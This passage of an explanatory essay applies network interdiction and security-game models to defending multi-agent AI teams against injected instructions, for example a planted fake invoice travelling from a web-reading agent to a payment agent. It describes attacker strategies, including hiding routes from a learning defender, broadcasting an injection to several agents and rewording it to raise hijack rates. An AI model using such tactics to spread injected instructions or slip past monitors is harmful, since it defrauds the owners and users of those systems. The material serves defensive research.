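As with two routes, the random plan depends on keeping the draw secret. An attacker who sees it succeeds 70% of the time, so an owner who can't hide it is better off with the fixed cut. Cutting all three routes works against every attacker in the table, and the static test is accurate in this case because the attacker has no other route to switch to. But with all three cut, the payment agent gets no messages and the bills go unpaid.

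Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, showed how much secrecy can help in the maximum-flow version. With Γ cuts, the attacker can move at most Γ + 1 times as much past the best visible cuts as past the best hidden random ones. For one cut, the limit is a factor of two, compared with about 1.5 in the three-route example. Two equally good routes would give the full factor of two, because an attacker who sees the cut can always take the other route, while one who can't see it is stopped half the time.

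Bertsimas and colleagues also compared opponents who can redirect goods at each junction with opponents who must fix every route in advance. Against random cuts, opponents who can redirect move up to Γ times as much, but they have no advantage when there is only one cut. An injected instruction that tells each agent to pass it on to whichever agents are listening resembles an opponent who can redirect, so a test that sends the instruction along fixed routes may underestimate its spread.

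### Turning two levels into one program

In larger networks the routes overlap, and the owner needs a general method for choosing visible cuts. Let xₑ be 1 if the owner cuts edge e and 0 if not, let cₑ be the cost of cutting it, and let b be the budget. In the shortest-path version, the owner makes the attacker's shortest route as long as possible:

max over x of [ min over routes P of Σ (ℓₑ + M·xₑ) ], with Σ cₑxₑ ≤ b

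The inner sum covers the edges on route P, and M is a penalty large enough to keep the attacker off any cut edge. The maximum-flow version suits an attacker who wants to move as much as possible, such as someone copying stolen data out through channels of limited size. If uₑ is the capacity of edge e and yₑ is the amount sent along it, the owner solves

min over x of [ max flow from start to end, with yₑ ≤ uₑ(1 − xₑ) ], with Σ cₑxₑ ≤ b

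Both are Stackelberg games, in which the owner chooses first (the outer level) and the attacker then makes its best response (the inner level). Ordinary optimization software can't solve them as written, because one side maximizes and the other minimizes.

Duality removes the conflict. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, in which a minimum becomes a maximum or the reverse, and under mild conditions both have the same optimal value. For shortest paths, picture the agents as beads and the edges as strings cut to the edges' lengths. If someone pulls the first and last beads apart, they stop when the shortest chain of strings between them goes tight. The shortest distance is thus also the largest separation that the strings allow. If πᵢ is the position of agent i, s is the web reader and t is the payment agent, the two levels become one:

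max over x and π of (π_t − π_s), with πⱼ − πᵢ ≤ ℓᵢⱼ + M·xᵢⱼ for every edge from i to j, and Σ cₑxₑ ≤ b

Software can now choose the cuts and the positions together, since both are maximizations.

For maximum flow, duality gives the max-flow min-cut theorem, which states that the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of edges whose removal would separate the start from the end. This turns the attacker's maximization into a minimization, like the owner's. Royset and Wood describe the owner's resulting problem as finding the separating set with the least capacity left after the budget is spent removing as much of that set's capacity as possible. *A branch-and-cut algorithm for submodular interdiction games* (Tanınmış and Sinnl, 2021) lists studies of drug and nuclear smuggling among those that solve the problem through duality.

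The single program can still take a very long time to solve. Both versions are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Maximum-flow interdiction is NP-hard even if every edge costs the same to cut. *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (Croella, Furini and colleagues, 2026) notes that shortest-path interdiction is already NP-hard with one starting point and one destination. The difficulty comes from having to cut each edge completely or not at all, since the problem becomes easy when the defender can lengthen edges by any amount. An owner can also quickly find the cheapest set of cuts that completely separates the start from the end. The hard part is choosing the best cuts when the budget is too small for complete separation.

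In a small team, a computer can try every way to cut three edges. Ten agents have at most 90 edges between them, which gives 117,480 combinations. A network like Vaid's, with 256 agents that each read six neighbors, has 1,536 edges and about 70 trillion ways to cut five.

M also affects the solving time. If M is too small, the attacker in the program may use a cut edge, and the answer is wrong. Solvers usually begin by allowing fractional cuts, and if M is very large, a hundredth of a cut on each of many edges makes them all look long, so the first estimate is far too optimistic. Croella and colleagues calculated smaller penalties that are still valid, one for each combination of edge and starting point. They tested these on a version of the problem in which the defender increases the sum of the distances between all pairs of points. With the best of these penalties, the solver finished 190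 of 229 cases within half an hour, compared with 52 with a single large penalty.

A sum over all pairs of agents is the wrong objective when the attacker can choose where to enter, because the attacker will use the easiest pair. An owner with several exposed agents can add an artificial starting point, connect it to each of them with an edge of length zero, and then solve the ordinary problem with a single starting point.

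Israeli and Wood's faster methods avoid considering every route at once. The owner finds the best cuts against a short list of routes, then uses a shortest-path calculation to find the attacker's best reply and adds it to the list. The process ends when the reply is no better for the attacker than the routes already on the list. In the three-route example, the list starts with the planner's route, so the owner cuts it. The attacker replies with the reviewer's route, and the owner adds that to the list. Cutting the planner's route is still the owner's best choice, and the attacker can't do better than 60%, so the process stops. Israeli and Wood report that methods of this kind were orders of magnitude faster than solving the single program directly.

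A static test stops this process after the first cut and reports 0%. Testers of agent defenses could run the whole loop, replacing the shortest-path calculation with a search for new attacks. *An Iterative Security Game for Computing Robust and Adaptive Network Flows* (Ghosh and Jaillet, 2019) uses a similar loop with the roles reversed, where an operator sends goods through a network and an attacker breaks edges. In each round, the attacker makes the best attack against the current plan, and the operator then finds a plan that withstands every attack so far.

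### Why a ranked list of edges misleads

An owner can miss the best set of cuts by scoring each edge once for how much cutting it would hurt the attacker, then cutting from the top of the list as far as the budget allows. *Network Interdiction* (Billingham and Martinez, 2022) gives a small example, in which a network carries up to 20 units from point A to point F and the goal is to stop the flow. The best single cut is the edge from A to D, which reduces the flow to 5. Two different pairs of cuts reduce it to zero, but neither includes the edge from A to D.

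Something similar can happen in an agent network whose routes overlap. Suppose a web reader sends messages to a planner, and an injected instruction survives that step with probability 0.9. The web reader also writes to a reviewer and a bookkeeper, but they usually reject instructions in raw web text, so the probability there is 0.2. The planner writes to both of them, and both write to the payment agent. An instruction survives each of these four edges with probability 0.9. The attacker's best route passes through the planner and succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of the time.

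| Edges cut | Attacker's best remaining route |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Web reader to planner | 18% |
| Reviewer to payment agent | 73% |
| Bookkeeper to payment agent | 73% |
| Web reader to planner, plus any one other edge | 18% |
| Reviewer to payment agent and bookkeeper to payment agent | 0% |

The best single cut is the edge from the web reader to the planner. The best pair is the two edges into the payment agent, each of which is worthless alone because the attacker simply uses the other. A ranked list puts both of them at the bottom. An owner who makes the best single cut this month and adds a second next month gets nothing for the second, and would have to restore the first edge and start again. (Cutting both edges into the payment agent makes sense only if it can get its orders elsewhere, for instance from a member of staff.)

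Two cuts can therefore have a greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects. They can also have a smaller one, for example when both are on the same route and the first already blocks it. *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction* (2026) gives conditions for distinguishing these cases, and some of the conditions depend only on where the cuts are. Using them made interdiction problems on real networks of up to 7,388 nodes about ten times faster to solve.

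Billingham and Martinez applied their approach to a US military transport network with about 3,800 points and 5,200 links, and added a defender who protects some of them before the attack. They recommend solving the problem again for each budget. The owner of an agent network could likewise solve it again whenever the limit on cuts changes or someone adds an agent.

### What each side knows

So far the attacker has known every survival probability. In *Shortest path network interdiction with asymmetric information* (2008), Bayrak and Bailey consider an attacker who knows less than the defender. If the owner cuts the planner's route, an attacker who wrongly believes that the bookkeeper's route is better than the reviewer's will take the bookkeeper's and succeed 50% of the time instead of 60%. A defender who knows about such mistakes can choose cuts that exploit them.

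In Hartmann and Naghizadeh's version, the attacker sees the cuts but has to predict the edge lengths from past data. Its model is trained either to predict lengths accurately or to choose the right route, and the second method usually leads to better decisions. But on an undefended network, the second method gives a perfect score to any estimates that rank the planner's route first, even if they rank the other two in the wrong order. That mistake affects the attacker's choice only after the owner cuts the planner's route.

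In the experiments, training on route choice often did worse than training on accurate lengths once the defender made cuts. It regained its advantage when the training examples included networks with cuts, and on small networks random cuts worked about as well as worst-case ones. An attack developed on an undefended agent team may have the same weakness, so its failure against a pruned team is poor evidence that pruning would stop attackers who have practiced on pruned teams.

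*On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2018) studies a defender who starts with an incomplete map of the network and learns that an edge exists, and how long it is, when the opponent uses it. In each round, the defender blocks up to k edges, choosing the best set on the map so far. Borrero and colleagues had already shown that if the opponent always takes the shortest open route, then after a finite number of rounds this policy's cuts are as good as if the map had been complete from the start.

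That guarantee assumes an attacker who doesn't think ahead. A strategic attacker knows that each attack shows the defender a route, and may take a worse route now to keep a better one open. In the three-route team, suppose the owner knows none of the routes at first and, after each attack, cuts the best one seen so far. An attacker could send a small fake invoice through the reviewer, wait for the owner to cut that route, and then send a large one through the planner with an 80% chance of success. If the attacker had used the planner first, the owner would have cut that route, and the large invoice would have had only a 60% chance.

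Ketkov and Prokopyev count every trip equally, so their attacker gains nothing by saving a route for a more valuable trip. Their strategic method still consistently beat always taking the shortest open route, including when the defender's observations were noisy. Finding the best strategy is NP-hard for the attacker even with only two rounds, but a rule of thumb was enough to gain an advantage. A defense that learns from past attacks therefore needs to be tested against attackers who choose what to reveal.

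The attacker and defender can both learn at once. *An Evolving Asymmetric Game for Modeling Interdictor-Smuggler Problems* (Allain, 2016) simulates a smuggler and a defender who each have private information and adjust to each other over many rounds. Some of the defender's sensors are visible and others are hidden. Private information greatly changed both the play and the outcome compared with a game in which both sides knew everything. *Simulation-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Network Interdiction Games* (Wang, 2025) includes a small experiment in which a defender protected three links, an attacker cut two, and both learned by trial and error. After 1,000 rounds, both had settled on mixed strategies, and the defender kept an expected flow of more than 4 units, compared with 3.5 when each side assumed the other would choose among its options with equal probability.

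An owner could also try to hide the network from the attacker. In *Network Attack and Defense*, Lanctot and Cornelius had a learning program break up networks by removing as few points as possible, after a defender had hidden some of the links. Hiding links made the attack less effective, and choosing which ones to hide worked better than hiding them at random. But the benefit grew more slowly than the number of hidden links, and the attack still beat chance until nearly all of them were hidden. The result applies only loosely to injected instructions, because this attacker was trying to fragment the network rather than cross it.

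Owners shouldn't assume that the layout of an agent network is secret. The random cut in the three-route example works even if the attacker knows the layout, as long as the draw for the current task stays hidden.

### Where agents differ from smugglers

Unlike a smuggler, who can take only one route at a time, a message can travel along several at once. Suppose the injected text gets the web reader to send the instruction to the planner, the reviewer and the bookkeeper together, and the three chances of success are independent. If the owner cuts the planner's route, the attack fails only if both remaining copies fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, rather than 60%. The random cut now does worse than the fixed one, with a loss of about 85%, because its earlier advantage came from making the attacker guess which route was open, and this attacker can try them all. Before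 relying on random cuts, an owner would need to stop one message from spreading to several agents.

Unlike smuggled drugs, messages can also change on the way. An agent that summarizes a message may drop the false bank details, so the message arrives but the attack fails. Or the planner may restate the instruction as its own decision, making the payment agent more likely to obey. The chance of the attack getting through the second edge then depends on what happened on the first, so multiplying separately measured probabilities gives the wrong answer. A tester can avoid this by measuring whole routes, though there may be too many to measure.

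The survival probabilities are uncertain. Cormican, Morton and Wood's *Stochastic Network Interdiction* (1998) accounts for chance by minimizing the expected flow when cuts sometimes fail and capacities are uncertain. But in agent networks, the attacker partly controls the survival probabilities, because a better-written injection can raise them, as CAISI's hijacking tests showed.

Suppose an attacker finds wording that raises the chance of success through the reviewer's route from 0.6 to 0.9. If the planner's route is always cut, the loss rises from 60% to 90%. The random cut leaves the reviewer's route open 68% of the time, so the loss rises from 41% to 61%. An owner who has no reliable estimates can cut each route a third of the time. An attack confined to one route can then succeed at most two-thirds of the time, however persuasive its wording.

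Finally, a smuggling route has no value to the police, whereas an agent network's edges carry work that the owner wants done. The cost cₑ can represent some of this if it is set higher for more useful edges. But the programs add these costs together, and the loss from cutting several edges can differ from the sum of the losses from cutting each one alone. If the planner and the bookkeeper both tell the payment agent how much an invoice is for, cutting either edge does almost no harm, but cutting both stops the payment. An owner who sets each edge's cost by what the team loses without that edge would set both costs near zero, and the program could then choose to cut both.

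## Quarantine as a three-stage game

Pruning happens before an attack and quarantine after it, and an owner has to divide limited resources between them. *Multilevel Approaches for the Critical Node Problem* (Baggio, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) combines both in a single game. The defender first makes some nodes of a network immune. The attacker then infects some of the others. Finally, the defender isolates some nodes that are still healthy, and the infection spreads through the rest of the network. The paper considers viral attacks and cascading failures, but the order of moves also suits an owner who strengthens a few agents in advance and quarantines others after an alarm.

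### The rules as a program

Nabli, Carvalho and Hosteins (2020), in *Complexity of the Multilevel Critical Node Problem*, write the game as a max-min-max program. For each agent v, let zᵥ be 1 if the defender hardens it, yᵥ be 1 if the attacker infects it directly, and xᵥ be 1 if the defender isolates it. Let αᵥ be 1 if the agent is healthy at the end. When every agent has the same value and costs the same to harden, infect or isolate, the program is

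max over z [ min over y [ max over x Σ αᵥ ] ]

with Σ zᵥ ≤ Ω, Σ yᵥ ≤ Φ and Σ xᵥ ≤ Λ

αᵥ ≤ 1 + zᵥ − yᵥ for every agent v

αᵥ ≤ αᵤ + xᵥ + zᵥ for every edge from u to v

Ω, Φ and Λ are the budgets for the three moves. The first condition on α means that an agent the attacker infects is lost unless the defender hardened it. The second means that an agent that reads an infected agent's messages is also lost, unless the defender hardens or isolates it. Each player sees all the earlier moves.

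The defender can isolate only a healthy agent, not one the attacker chose, and the isolated agent then acts as a firebreak. G-Safeguard instead isolates the suspected agent. A firebreak makes sense when the infected agent has already sent its messages but the defender can still keep another agent from reading them. If the defender could always silence the infected agent before it sent anything, quarantine would save all the other agents and hardening would add little.

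### Nine agents and one move each

Suppose a team has two groups of four agents, L1 to L4 and R1 to R4. Within each group, every agent reads every other agent's messages. A connector, C, exchanges messages with L1 and R1, and nothing else links the groups. The defender can harden one agent, then the attacker can infect one, and then the defender can isolate one.

With quarantine alone, the defender answers an attack on L2 by isolating L1. The infection spreads from L2 to L3 and L4, and the other six agents survive. But an attack on C threatens both groups, and the defender can protect only one. Isolating L1 saves the four agents in the left group, but C and the right group are lost. The table gives the number of agents saved when the defender chooses the best agent to isolate each time.

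| Hardened first | Attack on L1 | Attack on L2 | Attack on C | Attack on R1 | Attack on R2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | – | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| L1 | – | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| L2 | 6 | – | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Hardening C guarantees six survivors, and no other choice guarantees more than five. If a test always starts at L2, six agents survive with or without this hardening, so an owner who relied on the test would conclude that hardening C has no benefit. The owner would choose to harden L1 instead, which leaves seven survivors in the test but only five if the attacker starts at R1. Measured in agents lost, the evaluation gap is two for quarantine alone, two for hardening L1, and zero for hardening C.

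These totals count an isolated agent as saved, although it no longer works for the team. If we count only healthy, connected agents, quarantine alone guarantees three and hardening C guarantees five.

### Searching for the best hardening

Duality turns two-level interdiction problems into single programs, but it doesn't apply directly here because the last move consists of yes-or-no choices. Baggio and colleagues' method includes a relaxed version of the problem in which the defender may isolate fractions of agents. Duality works on that version and merges the last two moves into one program, which can be solved to produce candidate attacks. Fractional isolation overstates what the defender can do, so the solver still has to find the best way to isolate whole agents for each attack.

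To choose the hardening, their baseline method builds up a list of attacks, much as Israeli and Wood's method builds up a list of routes. Each new attack gets its own copy of the isolation variables, because the defender can respond to each attack differently. On the nine-agent team, a search that begins with the test at L2 could run like this:

| Attacks on the list | Best hardening against the list | Saved against the list | Attacker's best reply | Saved after the reply |
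|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | L2 | 9 | C | 5 |
| L2, C | L1 | 7 | R1 | 5 |
| L2, C, R1 | C | 6 | L2 | 6 |

The third column is what the owner would expect from testing only the listed attacks, and the last column is what the hardening guarantees. The search stops when the two agree. (Hardening R1 does as well as C against the third list, and a solver that tried it first would need another round.)

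*Curriculum learning for multilevel budgeted combinatorial problems* (Nabli and Carvalho, 2020) reports that the fastest exact method then known took 29 seconds on graphs of 20 points and about 14 minutes on graphs of 100, with budgets of at most three for each move. A shortcut chooses the hardening as if there would be no isolation, then works out the attack and the isolation separately. Its average error was 0.3% to 7.6%, depending on graph size. Nabli and Carvalho also trained a neural network to play both sides. It took under nine seconds and came within about 5% of the right answer on graphs of up to 80 points, but was off by 50% on graphs of 100, largely because of one bad case.

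They also warn that, in any simulated attack, a hardening has a definite value only if the later moves are the best available. Mistakes by the simulated attacker make the hardening look better than it is, while mistakes in the simulated defender's last move make it look worse.

General-purpose solvers have since outperformed the baseline method overall. *A Search-Based Algorithm for Multistage Robust Discrete Linear Optimization and its Implementation* (2022) compares them on 2,297 cases of this game, with a limit of 30 minutes per case. The baseline solved 1,872 cases. Yasol, which searches the tree of moves and countermoves, solved 2,059. EQuIPS, which uses a growing list of countermoves (Hartisch and Chew, *An Expansion-Based Approach for Quantified Integer Programming*, 2025), solved 1,939. The baseline still solved the most cases on public real-world graphs, and the comparison did not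 include Baggio and colleagues' more specialized methods.

### Why larger networks are so much harder

With nine agents and budgets of one, a computer has only 504 combinations of moves to check. With 50 agents and budgets of three, there are about 4 trillion.

Nabli and colleagues showed that the last move is NP-complete by itself, even if the defender already knows who is infected and every agent has the same value. They proved that the whole game, with varying costs and values, is Σ₃ᵖ-complete. Σ₃ᵖ covers questions with three alternating parts, in this case whether there is a hardening such that, for every attack, there is an isolation that saves at least K agents. A solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but even a correct hardening is hard to check because the checker has to consider every attack and find the best response to each.

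*On the Completeness of Several Fortification-Interdiction Games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to undirected graphs where all costs and values are equal. An undirected graph is a directed one whose edges all run both ways, so the problem is no easier in general for directed agent networks. The paper also points out that such games have no compact single-level program, so the trick that worked for interdiction can't be extended to them. This matters for large networks but not for a team of ten agents.

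Protecting things before an attack, or fortification, can be much easier when the last move is easy. In the shortest-path version, the defender protects some edges, the attacker blocks others, and the defender then travels by the shortest route left. Leitner, Ljubić and colleagues (2021), in *An Exact Method for Fortification Games*, solved cases with up to 330,386 points. Their method learns something about every possible defense from each attack it finds. Suppose that an attack x̂ causes damage D(x̂) when nothing is protected, and that blocking item i adds at most dᵢ to the cost of using it. If wᵢ is 1 when the defender protects item i, then

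worst-case damage ≥ D(x̂) − Σ dᵢx̂ᵢwᵢ

The attacker can always carry out the unprotected part of x̂, and protecting item i reduces the damage by at most dᵢ. A single attack therefore sets a minimum on the damage for every choice of what to protect, but not a maximum. Likewise, a successful static test is solid evidence of a weakness, but a failed one doesn't guarantee that there is none.

### Protected hubs

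So far the connections have been fixed. Goyal and Vigier (2014), two economists, let the defender design them in *Attack, Defence, and Contagion in Networks*. A designer chooses the links and spreads units of defense over the points. An adversary sees both choices and places units of attack, and any that capture a point can move on to its neighbors. Where a units of attack meet d units of defense, the attack wins with probability

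aᵞ / (aᵞ + dᵞ)

where γ controls how much an advantage in resources counts. The designer wants large connected groups to survive, because the value of a group grows faster than its size. In a wide range of circumstances, the best design is a star with all the defense on the hub. Under other conditions, several hubs or several separate groups do better.

In a star of nine points with two units of defense on the hub, two units of attack, and γ = 1, the adversary captures two unprotected outer points and sends both units on to the hub, which falls half the time. Everything is lost if the hub falls, and seven points remain connected if it holds. When a group is worth the square of its size, the star is worth 0.5 × 49 = 24.5 on average after the attack, while nine unconnected points would be worth 7. But if each surviving point is worth 1 whether or not it is connected, the star is worth only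 3.5 on average and the unconnected points are still worth 7. Building an agent team around a hub therefore makes sense only if the agents gain a lot from working together.

A test's starting point matters even more in a star network. In Baggio and colleagues' game with budgets of one, a nine-agent star with an unprotected hub keeps only one healthy agent after an attack on the hub. With the hub hardened, it keeps eight. A test that starts at an outer agent gives a result of eight in both cases.

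Attack units are a poor model of injected text, because an attacker can copy the text as many times as they like. A hub that resists half of all attempts would withstand five independent ones only about 3% of the time. Complete immunity, as in Baggio and colleagues' game, is also unattainable for a language model that reads free text, since CAISI's contestants hijacked every model they were given. An owner could get closer to immunity by replacing the connector with an ordinary program that passes on only dates and amounts.

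Partial hardening still helps the nine-agent team. If C resists half of all infections, and the owner can't tell in advance which ones, the team can count on an average of five survivors. An attack on L1 is then the most damaging, because the owner has to isolate C in case it doesn't resist.

### Late, mistaken and unnecessary quarantine

The game lets the defender isolate an agent before the infection has moved at all. G-Safeguard acts only after a round of messages. Suppose the infection crosses one edge per round and the defender has to wait before isolating one healthy agent. The nine-agent team can then count on this many survivors:

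| Rounds before isolation | No hardening | C hardened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |

After one round, an attack on C has reached L1 and R1, and a single firebreak saves only the agent it isolates. If the owner could instead silence an infected agent, silencing L1 would save three. Hardening C makes delay much less harmful, because the infection can't leave the group where it began. In a test that starts at L2, both defenses still leave five survivors with a one-round delay, and hardening does better only once the delay reaches two rounds.

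The defender in the game also knows which agents are infected, whereas detectors such as BlindGuard miss some attackers and flag some harmless agents. If the owner mistakes an attack on L2 for one on R2 and isolates R1, four agents survive instead of six. An owner who knows only that one of the two groups is under attack should isolate C, which saves five agents either way. If C is hardened, five survive even if the owner isolates the wrong agent or none.

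The assumption that infection always spreads is the least realistic of the three. In Vaid's networks, fewer than half of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated too. Suppose each edge in the nine-agent team independently passes on the infection with probability one half. Without hardening, the team then loses 2.6 agents on average to an attack on C and 3.25 to an attack on L1. C has only one open edge left after the defender isolates L1 or R1, and the infection often fails to cross it, while L1 has three teammates to infect. C is the better target only when the probability is above about 0.74. Hardening C is still the best choice at one half and cuts the worst average loss to 2.25, but a tester who copied the attack from the original game would start it at the wrong agent.

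### Inspecting at random intervals

In practice the two sides don't take turns. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) studies an intruder who is already inside a company's network and can move several steps between inspections. It models the network as a graph whose points are weaknesses or compromised parts of the system, and every route leads to a valuable target. At random times, the defender chooses h points to monitor. An intruder who passes through one of them is always detected and has to go back one point. The defender doesn't know where the intruder is and gets no alerts before choosing the next set.

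Kouam and Rass prove that an intruder on an unmonitored route of L steps succeeds with the probability that there is time for at least L steps before the next inspection. This gives a simple formula if the intruder's steps come at random at an average rate λ and inspections at an average rate μ. The next event is a step rather than an inspection with probability λ/(λ + μ), so

P(success) = (λ/(λ + μ))ᴸ

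If the intruder takes one step per inspection on average, a two-step route succeeds 25% of the time and a three-step route 12.5%. If the intruder takes 100 steps per inspection, the success rates are 98% and 97%. Agents can pass on a message within seconds, so hourly inspections would rarely stop an instruction on its way from the web reader to the payment agent. The owner would have to check messages before delivery, as SAIGuard does.

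The three versions of the model differ in what the intruder knows. Take one route of two steps and one of three, with equal rates and a single detector that can watch either route:

- **The intruder sees the detector.** The defender should watch the short route. The intruder takes the long one and succeeds 12.5% of the time.
- **The intruder knows nothing** and considers every position of the detector equally likely. The short route looks better, so the defender watches it and the intruder never succeeds.
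- **The intruder has beliefs that the defender can influence,** for instance by leaking misleading signs of where the detectors are. If the intruder thinks the detector is more than twice as likely to be on the short route, the long route looks better. The defender can then watch the long route and stop every attempt. But an intruder who sees through the trick takes the short route and succeeds 25% of the time.

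Watching the short route therefore has an evaluation gap of 12.5 points if the only test uses an uninformed intruder. Relying on misleading signs scores just as well in a test against an intruder who believes them, but its evaluation gap is 25 points.

Kouam and Rass consider only fixed placements because, they say, companies find random ones hard to carry out. But software can easily choose at random. In this example, watching the short route two-thirds of the time and the long one otherwise limits the intruder to 8.3%, as long as the choice stays secret.

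The placements that Kouam and Rass calculated did much better than simple rules on attack graphs of a test network and two industrial robots. Well-managed misleading signals also let the defender recover part of what it loses by being observed.

The graphs contain no loops, on the assumption that an intruder has no reason to return to an agent it has already passed through. But agents do answer one another, and a cleaned agent can pick up the same instruction again from a teammate or from shared memory. The payoff also covers only a single interval between inspections, so these figures understate the chance that an intruder who keeps trying will succeed.

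## Randomized patrols at airports, ports and parks

Kouam and Rass note that random placements can be hard to carry out, but in 2007 police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to choose checkpoint locations at random. ARMOR solves a security game, in which a defender divides limited protection among several targets and an attacker then chooses one to attack. Related programs schedule US air marshals, Coast Guard boats, fare inspectors on the Los Angeles Metro and rangers who look for poachers. The use of these programs in the field has produced some of the few real-world measurements of a game-theoretic defense.

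### What the leader gains by committing

Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, use a small game to show why moving first can help. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both sides choose at the same time, the leader plays top because it gives a higher payoff than bottom whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays left, so the leader gets 2. But if the leader can commit to bottom beforehand, the follower plays right, and the leader gets 3.

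The leader does even better with a mixed strategy. If the leader plays top with probability p, the follower gets p from left and 2(1 − p) from right, so right is at least as good whenever p ≤ 2/3. When the follower plays right, the leader gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is 3.5 at p = 1/2 and reaches its maximum of 11/3, or about 3.67, at p = 2/3.

At that maximum the follower is indifferent, and the calculation assumes that the follower then chooses the action the leader prefers. A cautious leader can play top slightly less often and lose almost nothing. But if the leader plays top slightly more often, the follower switches to left and the leader's payoff falls to about 1.67.

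Commitment brings no such gain in a zero-sum game. The follower's best response is always the one that hurts the leader most, so the leader can't steer the follower toward a shared interest. The best mixed commitment is worth exactly as much to the leader as optimal play when both sides move at once. Committing to a single action can be much worse. For example, a player who announces "rock" in rock-paper-scissors will lose to paper. In the zero-sum version of the bill-paying team, the owner therefore benefited from randomizing but gained nothing from moving first.

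### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

Before ARMOR, the airport police set up one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and chose its road from a fixed sequence that eventually repeated, according to Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*. An observer who learned the sequence would know which roads had no checkpoint on any given date. ARMOR began randomizing the checkpoints on the inbound roads in August 2007 and the terminal patrols of bomb-sniffing dogs in November.

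Experts supplied the payoffs for each road and kind of attacker by considering how likely a checkpoint was to catch the attacker, which depends on traffic, and how much damage an attack by that road could do. Pita and colleagues did not make the game zero-sum, because even an attacker who is caught may value the publicity. The experts had to guess the attackers' payoffs because, as *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) points out, nobody could ask the attackers.

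ARMOR assumes that the attacker knows the odds of every police action and chooses the best response. The police don't know which type of attacker they face, so ARMOR gives each type its own payoffs and probability. For instance, there might be a 20% chance of a well-financed terrorist and an 80% chance of an amateur. This model is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, which researchers have also applied to web servers.

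A solver called DOBSS finds the best odds. Let xᵢ be the probability of police action i and pₗ the probability of attacker type l. Let qₗⱼ be 1 if that type attacks target j and 0 if not, and let each type choose exactly one option. Rₗ(i, j) and Cₗ(i, j) are the payoffs to the police and the attacker. The solver maximizes

Σₗ pₗ Σᵢ Σⱼ Rₗ(i, j) xᵢ qₗⱼ

with Σ xᵢ = 1 and, for every type l and target j,

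0 ≤ aₗ − Σᵢ Cₗ(i, j) xᵢ ≤ (1 − qₗⱼ)M

Here M is a large number and aₗ is the highest payoff that attacker type l can get. The left inequality means that no target gives the attacker a payoff above aₗ. The right one matters only for the target the attacker chooses, where it forces the payoff to equal aₗ. Together they ensure that every attacker chooses a best response. Pita and colleagues then replace each product xᵢqₗⱼ with a single variable so that standard software can solve the problem.

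The largest game had 784 ways to deploy the dogs and eight options for each attacker, who could strike one of seven terminals or stay away. An older method merges all the types into a single attacker whose plan sets an option for each type, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 plans for four types. DOBSS keeps the types separate. It solved the four-type game within 80 seconds, while the older method could not solve games with more than two types in 20 minutes.

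ARMOR then draws a schedule at random using the odds. With three roads and two checkpoints, it might choose roads A and B 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint, and ARMOR warns them if their changes depart too far from the calculated odds. Jain and colleagues report that the officers chose not to change the schedules. By January 2009, officers had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR.

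### Flights and harbors

IRIS, which the US Federal Air Marshal Service began using in a pilot program in October 2009, has to solve a much larger version of the problem. There are more than 17 trillion ways to put ten marshals on 100 flights. But the payoff depends only on whether the attacked flight has a marshal, so IRIS can work with 100 coverage probabilities instead, one for each flight. It must also give each marshal a tour that is possible to fly and ends in the marshal's home city.

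The payoffs determine how much coverage deters an attacker. In an example from Jain and colleagues, an attacker gains 30 from an unprotected target and loses 10 at a protected one. If the probability of protection is c, the attacker's expected payoff is 30(1 − c) − 10c, which is positive until c reaches 75%. Entering four such payoffs for each of 2,571 flights would have taken 10,284 entries, so the designers had users score general attributes of flights instead, which took 114.

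*PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that the Coast Guard began using in the port of Boston in April 2011. The system randomizes when a patrol boat leaves, which areas it visits and what the crew does in each. The first version planned trips between individual targets, which required travel times for hundreds of pairs and seemed to micromanage the crews, so the researchers grouped the targets into nine patrol areas. Every patrol starts and ends at the base and has to fit within a time limit.

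A contracted firm of risk analysts set the value of each target from the likely deaths, injuries and economic damage. Longer activities have a higher chance of stopping an attack. If that chance is A, and the Coast Guard's payoff is R when an attack fails and P when it succeeds, the patrol is worth

A·R + (1 − A)·P

For example, it is worth 50 when A = 0.5, R = 150 and P = −50. An and colleagues treated the game as zero-sum for simplicity, whereas ARMOR's game is not zero-sum.

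Many patrols visit the same areas and do the same things in a different order. PROTECT treats these as one option. It also drops an option if another does at least as well on every target and better on at least one. For patrols of up to 90 minutes, this cut memory use from 540 to 20 megabytes and solving time from 30 seconds to 11. After calculating the probability of using each option, PROTECT chooses at random among the possible orders, which makes the boats harder to predict.

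A random schedule can look faulty. One user noticed that none of 60 patrols started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. and asked whether the program was broken. If all 24 hours are equally likely, each hour has about an 8% chance of never coming up in 60 draws, so about two hours should be missing on average.

Defense Media Network reports that planners started with Boston partly because of its simple, constrained geography. New York followed in early 2012, and then Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*. These reports are too old to show whether the Coast Guard still uses PROTECT.

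### How well does the attacker choose?

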